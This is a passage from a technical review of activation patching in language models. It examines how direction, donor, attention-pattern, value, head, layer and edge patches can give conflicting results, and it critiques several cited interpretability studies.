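If two internal states $z$ and $z'$ give the same $h$, and $c$ is the same, then $Y$ is the same. Suppose a head takes a weighted average of two numbers. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the values 2 and 4, its output is 3. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the values 0 and 4, its output is also 3. Later components receive 3 in both cases, so the difference in weights and values doesn't affect them. A patch that writes 3 directly has the same effect.

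Replacing a head's output with an exact vector is one well-defined intervention if later components read nothing else from the head, even though many internal states could have produced that vector. Those states can still respond differently to later experiments inside the head. If a researcher moves all the attention to the first token, the output becomes 2 in one case and 0 in the other.

### When a description stands in for the vector

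Researchers seldom want to report a list of 768 numbers, so they say that they set the vector's component along a direction, or the name that the vector encodes. Setting the exact vector is guaranteed to be one well-defined intervention, but that guarantee does not extend to interventions described in these ways.

A direction gives the simplest case. Suppose that a head's output has only two coordinates, that both are 0 in the receiving run, and that later components compute

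$$Y = h_1 + 2h_2$$

The instruction "set $h_1$ to 1" allows both (1, 0), which gives an answer of 1, and (1, 5), which gives 11. A subspace patch copies some coordinates and keeps the rest from the receiving run, so which state it produces depends on the coordinate system. If the second coordinate is $h_2$, keeping it at 0 gives (1, 0). If the second coordinate is $h_2 - 5h_1$, keeping it at 0 gives (1, 5). Both systems have the same first coordinate and both patches are well defined, but their effects differ by a factor of 11. Allowing only rotations of the original coordinates would rule out the second system, but that restriction is the researcher's choice, and the network's computation may not conform to it.

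Different methods of setting a direction have the same effect only if later components respond only to the vector's value along that direction. In this example, they would have to ignore $h_2$.

The label for a patch can be ambiguous in the same way as "medium" cholesterol. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the name signal in the outputs of GPT-2 small's S-Inhibition heads, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77. When they reversed the position signal too, it fell to −3.16. "Reversed the name signal" could describe either patch, yet the two results differ by 4.93, much more than the 1.78 by which reversing the name signal alone changed the logit difference. "Reversed the position signal" is a better description because the model favours the wrong name on average whether the position signal is reversed alone (−0.99) or with the name signal (−3.16), although the size of the effect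 is still uncertain.

### Donors that differ in other respects

A researcher can remove the ambiguity by naming the donor prompts, but donors often differ from the receiving prompt in ways the researcher didn't intend to study. Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample to the three-experiment test shows how such differences can mislead. It has an input, a component, a parallel route that is on whenever the input is on, and three possible background conditions.

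| Background | When the component is on | When the output is on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | If the component and the parallel route are both on |
| 2 | Only if an experimenter turns it on | If the component is on |
| 3 | If the input is on | If the parallel route is on |

Silencing the component in background 1 turns the output off. Stimulating it in background 2 turns the output on. Turning on the input in background 3 turns on the component. All three experiments succeed and the values match, but the input does not influence the output through the component in any of the three backgrounds.

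Patching gives the right answer here if the donor and receiving runs share a background. In backgrounds 1 and 2 the component has the same value in both runs, and in background 3 the output doesn't depend on it, so the patch never has an effect. But if the donor run uses background 3 with the input on, and the receiving run uses background 2, the patch turns the output on. This result correctly shows what the component's value can do in background 2, but the input never gives the component that value there. In a language model, the backgrounds might be two sentence templates or two subjects of conversation.

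*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) compares donors that share a label but differ in content. Three language models had to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens following either the rule ABA, which repeats the first token, or ABB, which repeats the second. Wessel patched heads that seem to carry the rule from a donor prompt with ten worked examples into a receiving prompt with one. In the matched condition, the donor's last example was the one in the receiving prompt. In the shuffled condition, the donor followed the same rule but used entirely different tokens.

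In Llama 3.1-8B, the tokens hardly mattered. Accuracy on ABA was 83% with both matched and shuffled donors, and on ABB it was 83% with matched donors and 81% with shuffled ones. In Gemma 2-2B, shuffled donors produced only 69% of the matched donors' effect on ABA, and in Qwen 3-4B only 52%. Knowing that the heads carry the rule ABA is therefore nearly enough to predict the patch's average effect in Llama, but it leaves out something important in the other two models. Even in Llama, equal accuracy doesn't establish that the two donors led to the same answer on each prompt.

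### Shared keys as a side route

A finer site doesn't necessarily make an intervention cleaner. All three of Wessel's models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer of Gemma 2-2B has 8 heads and 4 sets, so two heads share each set. The other two models have 32 heads and 8 sets per layer, so four heads share each set.

The same patch can be fat-handed for one claim and not for another. Suppose a researcher overwrites a key that four attention heads share in Llama, to test whether one of those heads uses it, and the logit difference moves by 3. The other three heads might have caused the whole effect. The patch is fat-handed for a claim about the one head, because it can also change the output through the other three. It isn't fat-handed for a claim about the shared key, because all four heads lie on paths that start from that key.

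Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2018), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, discuss a hammer blow to an amplifier that smashes both a transistor and a disconnected heat sink. The amplification changes, but this is no evidence that the heat sink contributed to it. They propose that an intervention may change a whole and its parts together, since this is unavoidable, but may not directly change more than one part at the same level. They call such an intervention horizontally surgical. Overwriting a shared key fails a similar standard for heads, since it changes the attention of several heads in the same layer.

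Researchers can close this side route by overwriting the shared key while holding the neighbouring heads' outputs at their receiving-run values, or by giving each head its own copy of the key and replacing only one copy. The software Wessel used already gives each head separate copies of the matrices that compute keys and values, mainly to keep head numbering consistent across models. Replacing one copy of the key puts the network into a state it could never reach by itself, with heads in the same group reading different keys. That is acceptable for testing what one head does with a key, but not for predicting the effect of changing the real, shared key.

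Shared value vectors also limit the earlier argument about consistency. A researcher can set one head's output to a chosen vector by overwriting it or by changing the values the head averages. If other heads use those values, the second method changes their outputs too, so $c$ in the formula is no longer fixed and the two methods can lead to different answers.

Even in GPT-2 small, where each head has its own keys, a token's key is available to the head at every later token, so overwriting it may change the head's output at many positions. To support a claim about the head's behaviour at the last token, a patch must hold the head's outputs at the other tokens fixed.

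### Testing a particular case

To find out whether a description picks out one well-defined intervention, a researcher can vary how the description comes true and see whether the answer changes:

1. Name the variable, for example "the rule that the head's output carries", and say how to determine its value for any donor.
2. Choose donors that agree on this variable and differ in as many other respects as possible, such as tokens, word order and subject.
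3. Patch each donor's vector into the same receiving run, and compare the outputs.
4. Repeat with other receiving runs, and with donors that have a different value of the variable.

If $s$ is the description and $Y(r,d)$ is the output when donor $d$ supplies the vector for receiving run $r$, the description is safe when

$$s(h_d) = s(h_{d'}) \;\Rightarrow\; Y(r,d) = Y(r,d')$$

In practice, donors with the same value will rarely give identical outputs, but the spread among them should be small compared with the difference between donors with different values. Outputs are better compared run by run, because averages can hide the spread. If one donor raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, while another with the same value does the reverse, both have an average effect of 0.

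A large spread can come from a flawed variable or from the patch acting through a side route. To tell which, the researcher should repeat the comparison with the suspected route held at its receiving-run values, for instance by fixing the outputs of the other heads that share a key. If the spread disappears, the variable may be sound and the original patch was too broad. If it remains, the description probably leaves out something that later components use, and the researcher should either add it or report the range of results.

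A small spread across donors is good evidence only about the kinds of variation the researcher tried. If the donors differ in their tokens but all follow one sentence template, the spread can't show whether the template matters.

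## Patching an attention head's pattern, its values and its output

Patching an attention head's output replaces the combined result of its attention pattern and value vectors. This shows how the rest of the model responds to the patched-in vector, but not how the head computes that vector. Patching the pattern or the values alone can have a much larger effect than patching the output, even in the opposite direction.

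### A head with two tokens

Suppose a head reads only two tokens and each value is a single number. In the receiving run, the head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the values 10 and 0. In the donor run, it puts weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on the values 4 and 10.

| Patch | Pattern | Values | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.1) | (10, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| Pattern | (0.1, 0.9) | (10, 0) | 1 | −8 |
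| Values | (0.9, 0.1) | (4, 10) | 4.6 | −4.4 |
| Output | (0.1, 0.9) | (4, 10) | 9.4 | +0.4 |

Between the two runs, the head moves most of its attention from one token to the other, and both values change a lot. Later components receive only the head's output, which is nearly the same in both runs. A researcher who patched only the output might therefore conclude that the head does much the same thing in both.

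To see where the 0.4 comes from, write $A$ and $V$ for the receiving run's pattern and values, and $A + \Delta A$ and $V + \Delta V$ for the donor's. Multiplying out gives

$$(A+\Delta A)(V+\Delta V) - AV = \Delta A\,V + A\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,\Delta V$$

Each product means multiplying weight by value for every token and adding up the results. The first term on the right is the effect of the pattern patch, and the second is the effect of the value patch. The third is an interaction, which appears only when both ingredients change. Here it is $(-0.8)(-6) + (0.8)(10) = 12.8$, so

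$$0.4 = -8 - 4.4 + 12.8$$

Because of the interaction, the effect of the donor's values depends on the pattern they are combined with. They lower the output by 4.4 with the receiving run's pattern but raise it from 1 to 9.4 with the donor's. Likewise, the donor's pattern lowers the output by 8 with the receiving run's values but raises it by 4.8 with the donor's. As with two routes that cancel, the total effect is close to zero even though the separate effects are large, but here they occur inside a single head.

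The interaction is zero if the pattern or the values are the same in both runs. It is also zero if every value changes by the same amount, because the changes in the attention weights sum to zero.

The identity also holds for each output coordinate of a real head, because the output projection is linear, but it need not hold for the logits. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) likewise do not assume that the direct contributions of several heads add up to the effect of intervening on them, since the final normalisation and the interactions between later components can be non-linear.

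Looking at an attention pattern is not a reliable substitute for patching it. In the example above, the attention moves from one token to the other, but patching the head's output does not have a large effect. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that people can plot a pattern and read it directly, while a value vector is a dense list of numbers with no obvious meaning. People may therefore explain the effect of an output patch by what the head attends to.

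### Two patches that predict different answers

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) designed an experiment in which a pattern patch and an output patch on the same heads should lead to different answers. They studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times instead of running a long stack of different ones.

Wu and colleagues' small models learned to follow arrows in a graph. The input lists ten nodes, each with an arrow to a next node, and the models must find the node eight steps from a given start. They run a block of two layers six times to reach the answer. In what they call steering, Wu and colleagues then froze the weights and trained a linear map that changes the hidden state before a seventh run of the block, so that the model moves on by one more node.

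Suppose the donor run has reached node C, and its graph has an arrow from C to D. The receiving run has reached node A, and its graph has arrows from A to B and from C to E. Without a patch, the donor run's answer is D and the receiving run's answer is B.

- A pattern patch should make the head look up C, but in the receiving run's graph, so the answer should change to E.
- An output patch should bring over what the head found in the donor's graph, so the answer should change to D.

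In the graph models, pattern patches gave E in 77.8% of cases and output patches gave D in 80.9%. The researchers repeated the test on Ouro, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters, using ordinary sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and asking who has the letter after eight transfers. Pattern patches on 16 heads gave the predicted answer in 71.1% of cases, and output patches in 93.8%.

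The full counts for Ouro also include a patch on the values alone, and controls on 16 other heads from the same layers:

| Patch | B (receiving run's answer) | D (donor's answer) | E (donor's pattern, receiving run's content) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pattern | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Values | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Output | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Pattern, other heads | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
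| Output, other heads | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pattern from the wrong loop | 137 | 3 | 0 | 116 |

Patching only the pattern or only the values never produced the donor's answer, but patching the head's output, which replaces both, produced it in 240 of 256 cases. If the outcome is whether the model gives the donor's answer, the whole effect is an interaction between the pattern and the values.

The value patch usually left the original answer in place, but the values may still matter. Each prompt describes a circle of ten people, and seven of the ten transfers are the same in both prompts. The transfer of the letter to B is usually one of those seven, so the donor's values for that sentence probably identify B as well.

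The percentages for the graph models come from favourable cases. Wu and colleagues selected three models because their intermediate answers advanced sometimes by one node and sometimes by two. In each model they patched a single head, chosen using a separate set of graphs, and scored only pairs in which both unpatched runs correctly identified the current and next nodes. The Ouro test included all 256 pairs but only one trained model.

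### How much of the steering goes through attention

Wu and colleagues also compared steered and unsteered runs on the same input. If steering works by changing where the heads attend, then copying only the attention patterns from the steered run into the unsteered run should have much the same effect as steering.

Without steering, Ouro answered none of 256 eight-step questions correctly, and with steering it answered 251. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers. Copying the unsteered patterns into the steered run reduced the score to zero. Four other patches on the unsteered run also scored zero: the steered values alone, patterns from an unrelated graph, patterns from the wrong loop, and the steered patterns of 16 comparison heads.

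The results for the graph models are less clear-cut. Full steering raised accuracy from 39.2% to 99.7%. Copying only the steered patterns of all four second-layer heads at the answer token raised it to 61.6%, a little over a third of that gain. Copying unsteered patterns into the steered run reduced accuracy to 68.1%, which removed about half of the gain. The results varied between models. In one, a single head's pattern raised accuracy from 68.3% to 89.4%, and the patterns of all four heads together raised it to 93.8%.

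A further test used two maps, one advancing the model by one node and the other by two. Copying the second-layer patterns from the two-node run into the one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse patch raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Both runs read the same graph, so pattern and output patches should produce the same answer. A successful output patch therefore could not have shown that attention made the difference.

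Output patches also let Wu and colleagues locate the heads through which a fault introduced by a query patch reached the answer. They first caused errors by giving heads queries from a run with a different starting point, then restored the original outputs of selected heads. This repaired 74.0% of the errors in the graph models and all 249 in Ouro, while restoring comparison heads repaired 0.5% in the graph models and none in Ouro. In Ouro, they had disrupted the queries of 48 heads but restored the outputs of only 16.

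### Queries, keys, values and outputs in a vision-language model

In their experiment with panels of shapes and letters, Gandikota and colleagues divided the pattern further, into queries and keys. They used four kinds of patch on an attention head, each at one token of the receiving run:

- A query patch replaces the head's query with the donor's.
- A key patch keeps the head's own query but recomputes its attention to the image with the donor image's keys. It does this separately for each head, which avoids the problem of shared keys.
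- A value patch keeps the receiving run's attention weights and replaces the values that they multiply. Its effect on the head's output is the term $A\,\Delta V$ in the identity above.
- An output patch replaces the weighted average of the values, before the output projection.

The model was Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language part has 1,152 heads. For each search, the researchers patched every head separately and ranked them by effect. They used a second set of image pairs to decide how many heads to patch together, and reported results on another 500 pairs.

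Three groups of heads do different parts of the task. The binding heads act at the word that names the shape and determine which panel contains it. The relay heads carry that panel's location to the colon after "Answer", where the model has to produce the letter. The gaze heads then read the letter from the panel. The table gives the most common answer after each patch.

| Heads | Donor's queries | Donor's keys | Donor's values |
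|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Letter inside the donor's shape, in the receiving image (81.0%) | Letter where the donor image has the requested shape (83.1%) | No change (95.4%) |
| Relay | No change (86.9%) | No change (99.2%) | Letter in the panel that the donor run selected (87.5%) |
| Gaze | Letter in the panel that the donor run selected (74.0%) | No change (93.2%) | Donor image's letter, from the panel that the receiving run selected (93.7%) |

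The model reads a letter from the donor image in the last cell and from its own image in all the others.

Patching either the binding heads' outputs or the relay heads' values makes the model read the panel selected in the donor run, so the answers alone don't show that the two groups do different jobs. The binding heads compute the location by matching queries with keys, and the relay heads fetch the location after the model has computed it.

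The gaze heads show the same contrast as Ouro's heads. When the model had to list several letters, giving these heads the donor's queries changed where the model attended, and in 88.2% of cases it read the donor's next panel position in its own image. Replacing the heads' outputs brought over what the donor run had read there, and the model copied the donor's letter in 100% of cases.

Queries and keys also interact. Replacing only the queries of the binding heads gives one answer and replacing only the keys gives another, but neither is the letter in the panel that the donor run selected. Replacing both, in the ten heads that the two searches found, gives that letter in 95.0% of cases. When the researchers also replaced the values in these heads, the figure fell to 82.6%, although patching the values alone had left the answer unchanged in 96.8% of cases. Values that seem to have no effect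 under the receiving run's attention pattern may therefore matter under the donor's.

The division of labour is also imperfect. In 8.1% of cases, the query patch moved the answer to the donor's location instead of passing on only the request for a shape. Gandikota and colleagues explain that the location forms while these heads are operating, so some heads' queries already contain part of it.

Patching only outputs can also hide a difference between models of different sizes. The researchers searched for binding heads separately in each model. Patching these heads' outputs worked in 86.0% of cases in the smallest model (2 billion parameters) and 87.0% in the largest (32 billion). Patching their queries worked in only 37.5% of cases in the smallest model but 82.0% in the largest. Someone who compared only output patches might think that the models use queries and keys in the same way.

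Combining an output patch with an operation-level one can show how two groups of heads connect. Gandikota and colleagues patched the binding heads' outputs while holding the gaze heads' queries at their receiving-run values, and the model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held the queries of random heads instead, the patch still worked in 86.5%. So the location that the binding heads find affects the answer through the gaze heads' queries.

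### When an operation seems to do nothing

In some heads, almost the entire effect of an output patch comes from the values. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama 2-7B reassembles words split into multiple tokens, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They patched from a word the model reassembles well into one it reassembles badly, such as "error", split into "err" and "or". They measured how close the model's representation of the second word came to its representation of "poor" as a single token.

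Replacing the outputs of three heads closed 39% of the gap between the unpatched run and the donor run. Nearly all of this effect came from the values at the first piece of the word, and patching queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. The heads also reinforced each other, since patching one alone closed 17% of the gap and patching the other two together closed 7%, which adds up to 24%.

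The experiment's design partly explains the null result for the queries. Both words end in the same piece, and the heads compute their queries from that piece before any information from the first piece has reached it, so a query patch had little to change. The null result for the keys is more informative because the first pieces differ. But it applies only to pairs like these, and a change in attention produced by another pair of prompts might still affect the heads' output.

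### Which patch a claim needs

Patching a head's output is enough to support a claim about what the head contributes to the answer. Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, prompts with either 50 B's and 150 C's or 150 B's and 50 C's, and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. When all the B's came first, setting one head's output to zero removed 91% of the difference. Replacing that output with its average from the other condition reproduced the difference to within about 3%. This is good evidence that the head's output carries the effect of the counts, but it doesn't show whether the head attends to different tokens when the counts change or takes different information from the same ones.

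More specific claims need more specific patches:

- To show that a head changes the answer by looking somewhere else, researchers should replace its pattern and keep its values. The newly attended token should hold different content in the two runs, so that the pattern and output patches predict different answers.
- To show that the head looks there because of what the question asks, they should replace its queries and keep its keys.
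- To show that the head supplies the content of the answer, they should replace its values and keep its pattern, using a donor whose values differ at the tokens that the receiving run attends to.

Patching only the pattern or only the values can give a different result from patching the output without contradicting it, as with node and edge patches. But patching the pattern and values together must give the same result as patching the output, because it produces the same vector. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the code probably has a mistake.

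Researchers can draw wrong conclusions when they treat one patch as a substitute for another. In the two-token example, the −8 for the pattern patch shows that the head's attention has an effect, which researchers could miss if they looked only at the +0.4. The claim that steering works almost entirely through the patterns of the chosen heads fits the results in Ouro, but not those in the graph models. Researchers can avoid most such mistakes by running all four combinations: no patch, pattern only, values only, and both. This takes only two more runs than an output patch and its baseline, and it also measures the interaction between pattern and values.

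## Patching whole layers, single heads and single connections

Patching a head's output can hide large effects of its pattern and its values. Researchers run into the same problem with larger units, when they choose between a whole layer, some of its heads, and single connections. Patches of different sizes can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model for several reasons:

- **Cancellation:** the larger unit contains parts with opposite effects.
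- **Redundancy:** several parts can do the same job, so patching one of them changes little.
- **Incompatible states:** the patch mixes values from two runs in a way that the model can't process.
- **Mismatch:** the researchers make a claim about one thing and patch another.

It matters which of these is responsible. Smaller patches help with cancellation, but with redundancy researchers may need to patch several parts together.

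### A repair that works at only one size

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied an error that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, makes when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model always answered 9.11 when the prompt had the form "Q: ... A:", but always answered 9.8 when the prompt ended in "Answer:" instead. Sandoval copied values from a correct run into a wrong one and counted how often this corrected the answer.

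| What the patch replaces | Repaired answers |
|---|---|
| All of layer 10 | 0% |
| Layer 10's MLP block only | 0% |
| One attention head in layer 10 | 0% |
| Any eight even-numbered heads in layer 10 | 100% |
| Layer 10's whole attention output | 100% |
| The attention output of layer 9 or layer 11 | 0% |

Sandoval concludes that a full layer is too coarse for a repair and a single head is too narrow. After full-layer patches, the model produced strings of symbols and fragments of code instead of either answer. Sandoval takes this to mean that the two prompt formats lead to incompatible internal states.

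The size of the patched unit can't fully explain the garbled text. If two prompts have the same number of tokens and a patch replaces the residual stream at all of them, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the donor run, so the model should begin with the donor's answer, which was correct here. But Sandoval's prompts differ in length, and the patch covers only the positions that both have. The same position can hold different words in the two prompts, and any leftover positions keep their old values. The garbled text shows that the model couldn't use this mixture, not that a layer is too large a unit. A fairer test would use prompts that match token by token.

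The sample is also effectively much smaller than 1,000 trials. Sandoval reports that all 1,000 succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%, but they are nearly copies of a single observation because they repeat one prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks its most probable next token.

Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers. The model got three of them right in both formats, so there was nothing to repair. It got the fourth pair, 10.9 and 10.11, wrong, and the patch didn't fix the error. Counting the original pair, the patch therefore worked on one of the two pairs that needed it. Sandoval reports an 80% success rate, which seems to count the three pairs without an error as successes.

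The result about even-numbered heads is harder to believe. Sandoval writes in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads, but in a later section that any eight of the sixteen even ones are enough. One chart shows each even head repairing the answer alone, while the chart beside it shows that seven together never do. It is also not obvious why a head's number should matter. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary apart from the groups that share keys and values. If any sixteen of the 32 heads were equally likely to be the ones that repair the answer, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones would be about 1 in 600 million. An indexing error in the code would be a more ordinary explanation.

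Sandoval also describes the successful patch sometimes as replacing the attention output and sometimes as transplanting attention patterns, which are different interventions. The remaining evidence is that, for one pair of numbers, patching one layer's attention fixed the answer, while a broader patch with poorly aligned prompts did not.

### Answers spread over many heads

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) reports a larger experiment that compares patching a layer with patching heads within that layer. The researchers trained four language models on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training text contained two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as where the person had studied. The researchers gave each model an unfinished sentence about the person, patched attention outputs at the sentence's last token, and counted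 how often the model switched from one of the two facts to the other.

The donor values in the table come from a twin of each model that was trained on only one of the two biographies. Each row covers between 486 and 503 people.

| Model | Best whole attention layer | Top five heads of one layer | Thirty heads from any layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 10.8% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 44.9% | 80.5% |
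| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 49.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 31.8% | 92.1% |

Ordinary patching, which takes donor values from the same model's run on a different person, gave the same order. In OPT-2.7B, patching the best layer switched 64.9% of answers, patching five heads switched 56.2%, and patching thirty heads switched 98.6%.

These models have 25 to 32 heads per layer, so patching thirty heads across different layers replaces about as many heads as patching one whole layer. Patching a whole layer works better than patching its five best heads because the layer's other heads also contribute to the answer. Patching thirty well-chosen heads works better still because heads in other layers carry the same fact, in what looks like redundancy, and continue to support the old answer after a single-layer patch.

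It is less clear that smaller units are better in general. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the benefit of choosing heads from the benefit of choosing across layers. They also picked the thirty heads separately for each person, but used the same layer for everyone.

This seems to matter a lot. In a further test, they patched the same set of heads for everybody, choosing those that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the people. Patching these heads switched 46.9% of answers in Llama-3.2-1B (27 heads) and 51.5% in Qwen3-4B (24 heads). Both figures are lower than those for the best whole layer. To settle the question, researchers could choose the best layer separately for each person, or patch several whole layers at once.

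Patching more heads can make an intervention less effective. When Pham and colleagues set thirty heads in OPT-2.7B to zero, 47.6% of answers switched. When they left out the heads that contributed strongly to both facts and zeroed only the remaining heads, about fourteen per person, 99.4% switched. Zeroing the larger set had probably weakened the wanted answer along with the unwanted one, so the effects partly cancelled.

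All the patches did worse on facts about real people and events. Patching the best single layer switched between 14.1% and 42.5% of answers, depending on the model, and patching thirty heads switched between 35.4% and 61.1%.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a similar spread in the language model Pythia-1B, which tends to follow the labels on the examples in its prompt even when they are wrong. The donor prompt asked about the same item but had correctly labelled examples. Patching the attention output recovered 47.8% of the effect at layer 7, 42.4% at layer 11 and 25.9% at layer 10. These add up to more than 100%, so the layers' contributions probably overlap. No single head was indispensable, but four together carried most of the signal.

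### A running total and one layer's share

In some comparisons the two patches differ in more than size. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers while forbidding the most natural one, for instance the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model often gave the forbidden word anyway.

Rana patched 250 prompts, half of which the model had answered with the forbidden word. The receiving run's prompt included the ban on that word, and the donor run's prompt was the same question without the ban. At the token where the answer begins, Rana replaced either the residual stream after one layer or only that layer's attention output, and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability.

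| Residual stream replaced after layer (0 to 27) | 0–17 | 20–23 | 24–25 | 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model had obeyed the ban | Under 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Model had broken the ban | Under 0.01 either way | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Patches on a single layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

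After layer 27 the model only has to turn the residual stream into logits. Replacing the stream there reproduces the model's answer without the ban, so the effect of 0.38 is the ban's whole effect on that group of prompts, and one could calculate it without patching anything. The stream is a running total of what the layers add, and patching one layer's addition can hardly match the effect of replacing the total. The disagreement comes mainly from this mismatch, so it doesn't show that attention hardly matters.

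The small numbers show that no single layer's attention output at this token carries most of the effect. Several layers could still each contribute part of it, or one could compensate for another. To find out, a researcher could restore all the late attention outputs together and then, separately, all the late MLP outputs.

Rana estimated how much each block adds directly to the forbidden word's logit, but did not patch the MLP blocks. For prompts where the model strongly favours that word, the last MLP block added 12.4 when the model broke the ban and 9.7 when it obeyed. The last attention block contributed −0.8 and −1.2 in the same two cases. This suggests that the MLP blocks account for more of the difference, but a direct contribution doesn't show how replacing a block's output would change the answer.

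The early layers score zero for a different reason. The patch changes a single token, and later layers can still read the ban from the tokens where it is written. This redundancy between positions would hide an early effect no matter how large the patched unit was.

The negative numbers for broken bans also depend on which prompts Rana patched. Rana sampled fifty prompts from each of five ranges of the word's original probability. But 70% of all broken bans fall in the highest range, where the ban lowers the word's probability by 0.19 on average, so restoring the final residual stream there would usually raise the probability.

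These figures come from a corrected version of the study. In the first version, the code reused a stored state that earlier patches had modified, so Rana reran all the experiments. Anyone who patches many sites in a row could make the same mistake.

### Extra connections that lower the score

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small allows a cleaner comparison, because Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues originally kept the circuit's heads and recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues kept only the circuit's connections, at the token positions where the circuit uses them, the median score was well above 100%.

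The original node test also let the circuit's heads use connections that the circuit doesn't list. Removing these extra connections raised the score, so if the two tests were otherwise alike, the connections must together have favoured the wrong name. The node test did not reveal this cancellation. The two tests could disagree only because the circuit is a claim about connections, while the node test is a test of heads.

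A score is better the closer it is to 100%, whether above or below. The full model's logit difference is 3.56. A score of 87% corresponds to a difference of about 3.1, while a score of 120% would correspond to about 4.3, which is further from the full model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues find the high median concerning because this version of the test fits the original hypothesis best.

Several smaller choices moved the score as well:

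- Replacement values from single sentences with unrelated names gave lower scores than averages over such sentences, although the difference was statistically significant only for the node test.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions also lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more sentences raised the scores.
- The circuit did better on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary ... John") than on those that mention it second.

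Even the order of averaging and taking percentages affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the score is 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

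In the real data, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. Even among the middle half of prompts, scores differed by up to 50 percentage points. So 87% is a fair summary of the average, but the circuit reproduces the model poorly on many prompts.

Edge tests don't always give higher scores. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model with no MLP blocks. Its discoverers had tested it by replacing heads with values from another prompt. They might have trusted the circuit considerably less if they had replaced connections in the same way, and more if they had replaced connections with averages. The effect of choosing a smaller unit therefore depends on the replacement value.

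### Extra connections that do the work

Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which keeping extra connections made a circuit look much better. In their task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to copy the target. They built four sets of words, each from a different range of frequency in ordinary text, and a control set that mixed all four. They ran the search algorithm ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced the 75 circuits.

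The largest inflation, 85 percentage points, applies to the core of these circuits, the edges that occur in the circuits for all five sets of words, and not to the complete circuits. In the largest model, the core copied the right word about 12% of the time when the researchers kept only its own edges, and about 97% of the time when they kept every outgoing edge of the same components. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points.

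The core's score in the looser test is higher than the 88% that the largest model's complete circuits reached in the strict test, so a researcher who used only the looser test would think the core was the whole mechanism. That claim would be about certain edges, but the test also let other edges from the same components contribute. This is another mismatch, and redundancy makes it serious because many unlisted edges can supply what the core lacks.

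This looser kind of score is not always an upper bound. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend treating it as one, which works for their circuits. In the indirect object identification circuit, however, the extra connections favoured the wrong answer, and the node test gave the lower score.

They also asked whether circuits with different edges work differently. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency ranges shared about 37% of their combined edges, and two from the same range shared about 39%. Most of the variation therefore comes from the search, not from the words.

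For a more direct test, they added to the core the edges that ACDC had found for only one set of words. Depending on the model, these edges helped 81% to 97% as much on the other sets as on the set they were found for, whereas specialised edges should have helped mostly on their own set. The same edges had no benefit without the core.

In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the complete circuits. This is probably because small differences in the prompts determine which route ACDC keeps when several would work equally well. The copying still depends on the circuits, since removing a whole circuit left accuracy at zero in 69 of the 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the rest.

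Complete circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer ranges were right 92.1% of the time on the more common words, but circuits from the more common ranges were right only 71.7% of the time on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. This explanation is plausible, but it means the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

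Failing to find specialisation is convincing only if the test can detect it, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, knocking out attention heads impaired copying and knocking out MLP blocks impaired recall, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

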